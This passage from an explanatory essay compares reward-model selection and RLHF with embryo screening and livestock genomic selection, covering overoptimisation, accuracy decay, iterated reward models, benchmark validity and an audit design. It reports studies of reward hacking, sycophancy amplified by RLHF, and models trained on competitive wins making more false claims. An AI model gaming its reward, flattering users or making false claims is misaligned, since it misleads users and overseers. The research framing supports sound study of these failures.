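The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Yano and colleagues estimate a stopping point for each problem without knowing which answers are right. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and calculate n* from the formula above. Sampling stops at n*, but never before 32 answers. With the reward model that most often showed a decline, this saved a lot of computation and raised accuracy on the data where plain best-of-n got worse. The method assumes that the proxy gives right answers a higher score on average.

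Another remedy is to choose at random, with better chances for higher scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, compare two such rules. Soft best-of-n weights each candidate by e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ makes the choice stricter. Inference-time pessimism weights it by the score itself, with negative scores counted as zero. For three answers with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the chances are:

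| Rule | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-n (λ = 0.1) | 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.1% |
| Inference-time pessimism | 12.5% | 31.3% | 56.3% |

The milder rule loses less when the highest score is an error, but it also gains less when that score is right. Hsu and colleagues therefore adjust the rule to each prompt, making it stricter when high scores are rare and milder when many answers score near the maximum. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but not in the sense defined above, because their scores cannot exceed 1. They report better results than with fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

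Yu and colleagues change the score instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the score. On GSM8K, this removed most of the decline (see the table above).

On the other two sets of questions, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better than using the combined score. On BBH-Hard at n = 512, this gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone. The correction had been trained only on GSM8K, so the improvement came from a general preference for ordinary-looking answers. That preference can also reject an excellent answer because it is unusual.

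Methods that save computation can work against such caution. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives more candidates to prompts where the highest reward score is predicted to keep rising. It counts any higher score as a gain, so if a prompt's top scores come from errors, the extra candidates may produce more of those errors.

### Why embryo selection stays on the safe side

Choosing among ten embryos is much weaker selection than in the experiments where the target fell, with a divergence of 1.4 nats compared with 10 at the end of the 2022 experiment. The top embryo's score is on average 1.54 within-family standard deviations above the family's mean, or 1.09 population standard deviations if the parents' scores are uncorrelated. If the parents have average scores, about 14% of the population scores higher than this embryo. The embryo is therefore not an unusual candidate, and researchers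 can study many adults with similar scores.

The way the score is built also prevents extreme errors. Nobody carries more than two copies of a variant, so even a badly wrong weight can shift an embryo's score only by a limited amount. When a score adds up thousands of small contributions, the errors in the weights largely average out, and both their total and the sum of the true effects are close to normally distributed. The expected trait then rises almost linearly with the score, provided the slope within families is positive. A score dominated by one or two variants would be less normally distributed, though its range would still be limited.

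Meiosis does not search for weaknesses in the score, either, and embryos arise the same way as the siblings in whom researchers measured the slope. In the 28 large families described earlier, the gain in height was about what the model predicted.

This reassurance applies only to the trait the score predicts. Selection could still improve or worsen other traits that share some of the same variants.

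Much larger batches would reach scores for which there is less evidence. The best of 1,000 embryos from an average couple would score 2.29 population standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 90 exceeds. In the rare case that the parents' average was two standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 would score 4.29 above it, which about one person in 110,000 exceeds. Even a database of half a million people would contain about five such people, too few to show whether the trait keeps rising with the score, levels off or falls.

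The slopes measured so far can't show whether the line continues at extreme scores, because about 95% of people have scores within two standard deviations of the mean. If the effects of variants are purely additive, it will continue. If some combinations of variants have effects that their separate slopes don't capture, the score could be wrong for the rare embryos that a very large batch would put first. Similarly, the 16,000 reward model scores that looked normal to Kwa and colleagues provide little evidence about an error that occurs once in a million answers.

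## Repeated selection in livestock and in model training

A couple chooses among embryos once, and the choice doesn't affect how well the score works for the next couple. Livestock breeders choose in every generation, and the parents they pick produce the next candidates. Training a policy against a reward model is similar to breeding, because each update makes highly scored answers more common and the next answers come from the updated policy. In both cases, the score then has to rank candidates that differ from the ones used to measure its accuracy.

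Breeders use polygenic scores to select animals, a practice they call genomic selection. They estimate the score from animals whose traits they have measured, then use it to pick parents that are too young to show the trait or will never show it, such as roosters in a line bred for eggs.

### How selection uses up variance

Suppose a breeder keeps the 5% of animals with the highest scores as parents. These parents differ much less in score than the whole flock did. If scores are normally distributed, their variance is lower by a share k, which is 0.86 for the top 5%. In the next generation, half of the usual variance would come from differences between couples and half from meiosis. Only the first half shrinks:

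V_next = ½(1 − k)V + ½V₀

After one round of selection, the score's variance in the current generation, V, is 57% of V₀, its variance without selection. With repeated selection, V settles at V₀/(1 + k), or 54% of V₀.

Selection can reduce genetic variance even when no variant disappears, which geneticists call the Bulmer effect. A parent with an unfavourable variant at one position can reach the top 5% only with favourable ones elsewhere, so favourable variants at different positions become negatively correlated, and differences at one position partly offset differences at another. If selection stops, meiosis breaks up these combinations and most of the variance returns.

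The Bulmer effect also lowers accuracy, which breeders define as the correlation between the score and an animal's true genetic value. A score with an accuracy of 0.5 captures a quarter of the genetic variance. If that quarter shrinks to 54% of its size and the other three quarters stay the same, the accuracy falls to 0.39, even if every weight in the score is correct. *Response to genomic selection* reports the same value and compares it with choosing animals by their own measured trait:

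| Animals chosen by | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after repeated selection | Fall in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygenic score | 0.50 | 0.39 | 27% |
| Their own trait | 0.50 | 0.47 | 14% |

Selecting on the trait itself spreads selection over all the genetic variance, while selecting on a score concentrates it on the part that the markers capture. The Bulmer effect lowers σ and leaves δ unchanged in the formula for the gain, i_n × σ × δ. It does not affect a single choice among one couple's embryos, because they differ only through meiosis.

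Over many generations, selection also removes variants permanently. Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, simulated 50 generations of livestock in which the best fifth became parents. Genetic variance fell by more than 20% in the first three generations. After 50 generations of genomic selection, less than 20% of the original variance remained if variants did not interact across positions, compared with about 40% when breeders chose animals by their own trait. The score kept losing accuracy even though the simulated breeders re-estimated it every generation.

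### Accuracy from one generation to the next

Most variants in a score are only markers for a neighbouring variant that affects the trait. When chromosomes exchange segments in meiosis, a marker can be separated from the variant it tracks. If this happens with probability r per generation, (1 − r)ᵗ of their association remains after t generations. For r = 0.01, 95% is left after five generations, and for r = 0.1, only 59%. Selection adds to the loss. In the simulations in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, the associations began to weaken after about eight rounds, possibly because the nearest markers had stopped varying and the score then depended on more distant ones.

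Markers also show which families an animal descends from, but this information loses its predictive value much faster. Relatedness halves from parent to offspring, so accuracy based on it alone should fall to √½, or about 71%, of its previous value each generation.

In *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011) measured how accuracy declined in a commercial line of laying hens. They built scores for 16 traits, including egg weight and shell colour, from about 23,000 markers. Average accuracy across the traits was 0.43 in the first generation after training and 0.33 in the second. When they added the first of these generations to the training data, average accuracy in the second rose to 0.49.

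The updated training set was larger as well as more recent, which helps explain why accuracy ended up above its starting point. Accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.33 before the breeders had begun to select on these scores. Selecting on them would probably have made the fall steeper, as it did in an earlier simulation that Wolc and colleagues cite. They recommend retraining in every generation.

The accuracy of genomic prediction declines faster for some traits than for others. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* reports that in commercial pigs, accuracy fell by 19% for growth traits and 41% for fitness traits between the first and ninth generations after training. Including causal variants in the prediction may slow the decline. In the simulation study *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction*, this slowed it for one prediction method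 when the known variants explained 80% of the genetic variance, but not when they explained 5%.

Even the effects of causal variants can change if they depend on other variants. When Wientjes and colleagues included such interactions, the variants' effects after 50 generations of genomic selection correlated at only about 0.45 with their original effects, so weights that were exactly right at the start would have become very inaccurate.

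### The same steps in training a policy

The reward model learns from comparisons of the starting policy's answers. After enough reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model still has to score them.

Collecting more comparisons at the start doesn't solve this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly will make some errors, and fitting minimizes their average size over the answers in the training data. The reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers is therefore usually not the one that best fits a later policy's answers.

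Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting policy than best-of-n selection does. Picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10 nats, whereas training runs can pass 200. To reach 200 nats by selection alone, a developer would have to choose among about 10⁸⁷ answers. This comparison exaggerates the difference in how strongly the two methods select, because reinforcement learning diverges more to reach the same score, but it does show how unlikely the trained model's answers were under the starting policy.

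A trained policy loses variety, much as a selected flock does. When its answers to a prompt become nearly identical, they differ less in true quality. If the reward model's errors do not shrink as much, its accuracy within that group of answers falls, and GRPO magnifies the remaining errors when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Refreshing the reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the equivalent of retraining in every generation. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judges, and the researchers trained the policy against a much smaller reward model fitted to the large model's choices.

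In the first round, the large model's average score for the policy's answers dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the average score stayed positive at that divergence, and the gap between the two models' scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the small model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This gave it four times as much data by the end, but more data can't explain the whole improvement, because a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. Having answers from a more recent policy therefore helped too.

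The most reliable procedure was to restart from the original policy in each round and train it against the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, despite the newer reward models. A developer who restarts needs only more computing time to regain the lost progress, whereas a breeder who returned to unselected animals would need many generations.

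Updating the reward model more often can save a lot of human work. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model trained once on the original policy's answers with one updated after every 64 comparisons. The best version of their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the fixed reward model's results with 200,000. That version also chose the pairs whose outcome the reward model was least certain about, so the tenfold saving isn't due to frequent updates alone. Frequent updates also don't guarantee stable training. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed partway through, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small constant to the training signal for each answer.

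Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the reward model without new answers or labels. They retrained it on old comparisons, giving more weight to those between answers that the current policy was more likely to write. On a summarisation task, the share of the policy's summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Much of this gain probably came from another change, which was to penalise distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. The weighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised the probability ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014.

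Retraining brings a breeder's score closer to its target than it brings a reward model to its own, because the new records on hens are counts and measurements of real eggs, while a reward model is retrained on new judgements. If the judges prefer agreeable or confident errors, the retrained model will learn to reward those errors too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and converge on reward hacking that is harder to detect.

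### New combinations and new features

Breeding mostly recombines variants that already exist. In the simulation by Wientjes and colleagues, about 600 new mutations arose in each generation of 1,000 animals, and most disappeared immediately by chance. Recombination can still take a population far beyond its original range. If a trait depends on 100 independent variants with equal effects and frequencies of one half, an animal carries 100 favourable copies on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the maximum is 200. Selection could therefore move the population about 14 standard deviations without any new variants. Every variant in the final animals would have been common in the original ones, where researchers could estimate its effect.

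Gradient training has no comparable fixed list of parts. It adjusts the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the reward, and can produce a phrase, format or style of argument that appeared in none of the answers people compared. The reward model then scores that feature by extrapolating from the features in its training data. *CoRe* (2026) describes an extreme case in a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. Within a few hundred updates, the generator's videos had moved outside the range the reward model could assess, and all of them received high scores regardless of quality.

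A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so formally, training only reweights texts the model could already produce. Ackermann and colleagues rely on this to reweight old comparisons. But if the original policy would write an answer only once in 10⁸⁷ attempts, no old comparison includes it, and reweighting can't show how people would judge it. Developers then have to collect new answers, as Wolf and colleagues did.

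### Side effects on other traits

A score for one trait can also predict other traits, and selecting on the score changes those too. When selecting among embryos, the expected change in a second trait is i_n × σ times the slope of that trait on the score, measured between siblings.

The 2021 paper that estimated the gain in schooling also estimated one such effect. Choosing an embryo for education would raise the risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%, or one extra case for every 625 selected children. A very weak association could produce this increase. In the liability model, the increase requires a shift of less than 0.06 standard deviations, which would occur with ten embryos if the slope of bipolar liability on the education score were about 0.05. A couple could also select against bipolar disorder, but the bipolar score predicts less well than the education score, and selecting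 on both would reduce the gain in schooling. The association may also be weaker between siblings, as it was for education and BMI.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same kind of rule for language models. Let g be any measurable behaviour of an answer, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and let U be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. Best-of-n then changes the average of g by

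n × covariance of g and Uⁿ⁻¹

with the covariance taken over the original policy's answers to the prompt. Suppose 20% of the lower-scoring half of answers agree with the false belief and 40% of the higher-scoring half do, or 30% overall. The best of four answers comes from the higher-scoring half 94% of the time, so agreement rises to 39%.

Light training against the reward model changes a behaviour in proportion to its covariance with the reward. If a share p of answers shows the behaviour, the change contains the factor p(1 − p), so behaviours that are almost universal or almost absent hardly change. The same factor appears in the formula for how fast selection changes the frequency of a genetic variant. Heavy training can reverse the direction of the change, as it did for the number of facts in the word-count example. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models often gave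 agreement a higher score than correction, and behaviour changed in every configuration they considered.

### When one candidate's gain is another's loss

The target itself can depend on who else is selected. Hens in shared cages compete and sometimes peck each other to death, so a hen's yield depends on her neighbours as well as on her own genes. Suppose a variant adds five eggs to a carrier's yield but lowers the yield of each of her 11 cage mates by one. If she is the only carrier in the cage, she lays five more eggs. If all 12 hens carry it, each gains five eggs and loses 11, a net loss of six.

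Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, therefore housed each family together and kept or rejected whole families based on their results. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a comparison of this line with a commercial line from the same original stock, which breeders had selected for productivity in single cages for about 20 more years. None of the hens had trimmed beaks.

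| Line | Selection | Mortality in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Productivity in single cages | 89% |
| Control | None | 54% |
| Muir's | Family results in shared cages | 20% |

The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but Muir's line laid the most in shared cages. A more accurate score for yield in single cages would have made the problem worse, because breeders would have favoured aggressive hens more efficiently.

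The commercial line was not part of Muir's selection experiment, and its breeders may have changed other things in those 20 years. A later experiment with quail was better controlled. Muir and colleagues report that they selected two lines identically for body weight and varied only whether birds shared a cage with relatives or with random birds. Weight increased about ten times as much in the line caged with relatives, and mortality was 6.6%, compared with 8.5% in the other line.

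El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured side effects when language models compete. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Simulated readers picked the better message in each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. The table shows results for a version of the training that also taught the models to predict the readers' comments. The last two columns give the share of messages that another language model judged to contain false claims.

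| Model and task | Wins against untrained version | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate, so the direction of a side effect can depend on the model as well as on the reward. In Llama's sales pitches, false claims rose by 14% in relative terms, which is close to the 16% for bipolar disorder and also small in absolute terms. El and Zou pair this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales in their abstract, but the two figures come from different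 training methods.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 56% of 925 comparisons. But they had to pick one of two messages, so one seller could win only if the other lost. If both sellers trained their models this way, neither would gain an advantage on average, and buyers would see more false claims from both.

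## Testing whether a score can choose within a group

How much accuracy a score loses within groups varies so much between traits, reward models and tasks that users have to measure it for each new score. In a valid test, the candidates come from the same source and in the same group sizes as in the intended use, and the outcome labels are independent of the score.

Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes tests whose candidates were not siblings, as a couple's embryos are, though Herasight is criticising competitors. Genomic Prediction's website showed how far a child's risk falls when a couple selects from five embryos, but the company had calculated the figures for unrelated people. For type 2 diabetes, the website showed a 38% reduction, which Herasight estimates would be about 27% among siblings. The narrower spread of siblings' scores would account for about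 this much difference on its own, since 38/27 and 1/0.71 are both about 1.4. Any loss of slope within families would lower the 27% further.

Orchid, another seller, included age as a predictor when it reported how well its model predicted Alzheimer's disease. Age predicts the disease well among adults, but it can't distinguish between embryos in a batch, which are all the same age. Orchid later added a result that excluded age. For type 2 diabetes, Herasight calculates that Orchid's result with age would correspond to a score that explains 17% of the variance in liability, while its result without age would correspond to one that explains only about 5%.

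A test within groups can also be the wrong one when developers use a reward model to pick training data from a pool of answers to many prompts, because differences between prompts then matter. *Poolwise* compared reward models that differed only in whether their training included each prompt's average rating. The larger model ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better when trained without the averages (76.1% of pairs correct, compared with 75.3%). But when each version selected the top 30% of a pool, the one trained without the averages chose answers rated 0.12 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

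### Disease scores tested in siblings

Two preprints test disease scores within families, and sellers of embryo screening took part in both. Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, tested 17 scores built by Herasight and found no loss of accuracy for any except the osteoporosis score. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, tested nine scores in 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families. For eight diseases, accuracy was comparable to that among unrelated people. Their team includes the founder of Nucleus and a co-founder of Genomic Prediction.

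The results are plausible, because parents' genes have less opportunity to cause prostate cancer through the home than to affect schooling. But a test can also find no loss because it is too small. Comparisons between siblings get their information from pairs in which one sibling is ill and the other is not, and rare diseases produce few such pairs. Suppose a score explains 5% of the variance in liability and loses nothing within families, and siblings' liabilities correlate at 0.25. With 18,840 sibling pairs, the liability model gives:

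| Share of people with the disease | Pairs with one ill sibling | Ill sibling's average lead in score | 95% margin of error for δ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 0.24 SD | ±0.15 |
| 1% | 360 | 0.31 SD | ±0.33 |
| 0.34% | 125 | 0.34 SD | ±0.51 |

For a disease that affects 1% of people, this test would usually miss a real loss of a quarter.

Herasight acknowledges that simple comparisons between siblings are too imprecise for many diseases, so it reconstructed the parents' scores. If two siblings inherited different copies of a DNA segment from a parent, their DNA shows both of that parent's copies, but if they inherited the same copy, software has to estimate the other. Holding the parents' scores fixed lets people contribute to the analysis even if their sibling has the same diagnosis. Orchid's *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families* takes the same approach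 for the same reason. This approach narrows the margins of error but doesn't add cases of a rare disease.

Herasight also faults Genomic Prediction for selling scores that had not shown a benefit among siblings. In a 2022 paper on Genomic Prediction's health index, the reduction in risk was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 11 of 20 diseases. However, a useful score can fail that test if the sample is small. A small sample can also keep Herasight's own test from detecting a real loss of accuracy. Couples would learn more from an estimate of δ/β for each disease, with its margin of error.

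Wang and colleagues' test of a breast cancer score came from a fertility hospital and was funded by the CITIC Group and public bodies in Hunan province. They compared 74 women who had had breast cancer with 110 healthy sisters, each of whom had already passed the age at which her sister was diagnosed. The score's AUROC was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.68. The original version of the score had reached 0.63 to 0.64 in other cohorts. The interval is so wide that the score may work as well between sisters as it did in those cohorts, or may be nearly useless within families.

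### What adult siblings cannot show

Even a very large sibling study describes people born decades ago. Diets, screening and treatments will have changed by the time today's embryos reach the age at which most of these diseases appear. Siblings in a research database also had to volunteer and live long enough to join, and not all children of IVF patients would do both.

The measurement also differs, because researchers can read an adult's DNA from plenty of blood or saliva, whereas a laboratory has only a few cells from an embryo. Wang and colleagues note that predictions for embryos have not yet been validated. A clinic could check the measurement soon after birth by comparing the embryo's score with the baby's, but this would not show whether the score predicts the disease.

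### Which benchmarks predict the gain

Developers of language models can observe the outcome much sooner, but training a policy is expensive, so they usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with good and bad answers. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the good answer highest. Several teams have tested whether accuracy predicts the result of using the reward model.

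In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the preferences in their training data. Each model served as the gold standard once, with the other nine as proxies. The team divided the gain from using the proxy by the gain from using the gold standard, a measure much like recovery. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

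The most informative comparisons were between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between very good and middling answers for PPO, probably because PPO training moves the policy towards answers that were rare at first. Including more answers per prompt improved the prediction, even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs by how well they predicted the gap between the proxy and target curves for their 14 reward models. Measuring that gap directly takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model. One existing design, which compares a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4, explained only 3% of the variation in the gap for one of the two policies. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by recognising the style. A design with three right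 and three wrong answers from various models explained 94%.

The designs that best predicted the gap were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in the gap and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained 83% of the variation in PPO results. Choosing the best of 16 designs using only 14 reward models is itself selection by a noisy score, so the highest figures are probably somewhat inflated.

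*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one right and three wrong answers. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one policy on mathematics, coding and other tasks, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. They used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, and there the benchmark identified only the poor reward models. Those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced much worse policies because they had started from a different language model than the policy. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model instead of using the model itself.

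Most of these studies used another reward model or answers with known solutions as the target. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, used human votes. They used each of nine reward models to choose training examples for the same Llama model, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. InternLM2-20B was the second-best of the nine at picking correct answers in best-of-n, but the policy trained on its choices scored 1173, compared with 1178 for the Llama model without this training, a difference within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories best predicted the policy's score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits any weak area in the reward model.

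Results from 2026 are less encouraging. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The reward models' accuracy correlated with the policies' improvement at less than 0.4, and in some settings negatively. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow one user's preferences, predicted results better than two rival benchmarks, but still weakly. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write an explanation before their verdict. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, while a score that also checked the explanations correlated at 0.95.

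| Study | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with training results |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kim and colleagues, best design for PPO | – | 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | Identifies only poor reward models |
| Frick and colleagues, weakest categories | – | 0.80 |
| Shang and colleagues | – | Below 0.4 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |
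| *R-Align*, accuracy alone | – | 0.37 |

These figures are hard to compare because a correlation depends on how much the reward models differ. The 113 models in the RewardBench 2 experiment included very weak ones, which any reasonable test would identify. In *R-Align*, all accuracies were between 73% and 76%, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. Small samples also make the correlations imprecise. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.8.

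Still, best-of-n results were a poor guide to training when the same reward models were tested in both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three types of reward model did about equally well in best-of-n, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO.

### Ranking well but teaching slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the variance of the scores that a policy's answers to a prompt receive the reward variance. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

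(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the proxy, and it holds even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

A policy with two equally likely answers shows why. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, training raises the log odds of the better answer at the rate

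2p(1 − p) × (difference in score)

where p is its current probability. If the scores differ by 0.01 instead of 1, the policy takes 100 times as long to reach any given p. Best-of-n would pick the better answer immediately in both cases.

Multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant helps if they are all too close together, but not if most of their variation lies between prompts. Suppose a developer rescales two reward models so that each has an overall standard deviation of 1. If 19% of the first model's variance and 99% of the second's lies between prompts, their standard deviations within prompts are 0.9 and 0.1. In the simplified model, learning is then nine times slower with the second reward model. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for GRPO, even though it divides by each group's standard deviation.

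Reward variance also depends on the policy. The same reward model may give one policy's answers very different scores and another's nearly identical ones, so a benchmark that ignores the policy can't measure this variance.

Shang and colleagues add that some wrong scores speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.64. Training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which gives 0.0016 for the excellent answer and 0.29 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would be less accurate but would avoid this delay.

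They therefore tested a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. For now, a developer who wants to know how well a reward model works for training a policy has to train one with it and measure the result.

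### A worked audit

A developer using best-of-n can afford to test directly whether a score can choose within a group. Suppose they want to pick the best of four answers. They take 300 prompts from real use, sample four answers to each from the policy they will deploy, and ask people who can't see the scores to rate all 1,200 answers from 0 to 10. For each prompt, they subtract the average score from the four scores and the average rating from the four ratings. They then correlate the score differences with the rating differences across all 1,200 answers.

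The four deviations for a prompt sum to zero, so only three can vary freely, which gives 300 × 3 = 900 degrees of freedom. If the within-prompt correlation is 0.3, then

standard error ≈ (1 − 0.3²) / √900 = 0.03

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36.

The standard error can be larger in real data than the formula predicts. For the 5,000 prompts in Landesberg's main benchmark, the formula gives 0.008, but the published interval of 0.234 to 0.297 implies 0.016. One possible reason is that a few prompts with very unequal answers strongly influence the correlation. Landesberg obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculating the correlation, and repeating this 1,000 times. The developer should do the same. If their data behaved like Landesberg's, 300 prompts would give a standard error of about 0.06, and they would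 need about 1,300 prompts to reach 0.03.

The next step is to convert the correlation into an expected gain. If ratings of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-of-n formula gives 1.03 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.31 points over a random answer. Always choosing the highest-rated answer would gain 1.03 points on average.

The developer can then measure the gain directly by averaging the ratings of the top-scoring answers and subtracting the average of all ratings. This estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. Both estimates use the same ratings, so their errors partly cancel, and under the normal model they should rarely differ by more than 0.07. A measured gain of only 0.15 would suggest that the score separates bad answers from ordinary ones but can't identify the best, or that many top scores tie.

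To look for a decline, the developer samples 64 answers to each prompt and finds the top-scoring one among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People need to rate only the new winners, at most 600 more answers. If the correlation stays at 0.3 and the normal model holds, the gains should be:

| Candidates (n) | i_n | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |

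The expected increase from 16 to 64 candidates is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.07. So the audit would probably detect a fall of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. It also can't show what happens with thousands of candidates, or after training has changed the policy.

### Errors the audit cannot find

An audit of 300 prompts can miss rare failures. If the top-scoring answer is dangerous for one prompt in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that the audit will include none of those prompts.

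The most serious problem is an error that the score and the ratings share. Suppose 9% of the variance in people's ratings within a prompt comes from how confident an answer sounds, and confidence is unrelated to quality. A reward model that measures only confidence would then have a within-prompt correlation with the ratings of √0.09 = 0.3. The expected and measured gains would both be 0.31 points, and the gain would keep rising with n, but the chosen answers would be no better than random ones.

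Disease scores can have the same problem. If some variants make people more likely to see a doctor, carriers will receive more diagnoses, and a score trained on diagnoses will give those variants weight. The sibling who carries more of them will also have more diagnoses, so the score will pass the test even if the variants have no effect on the disease.

Finding a shared error requires a second kind of label, such as a program's test results, a check of each factual claim, or, for a disease, a scan of everyone in the sample. The developer could have experts rate the winner and one random answer for each of the 300 prompts. If expert ratings also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the measured gain will have a standard error of about 0.08, small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.31 from zero. This works only if the experts don't also favour confident answers.
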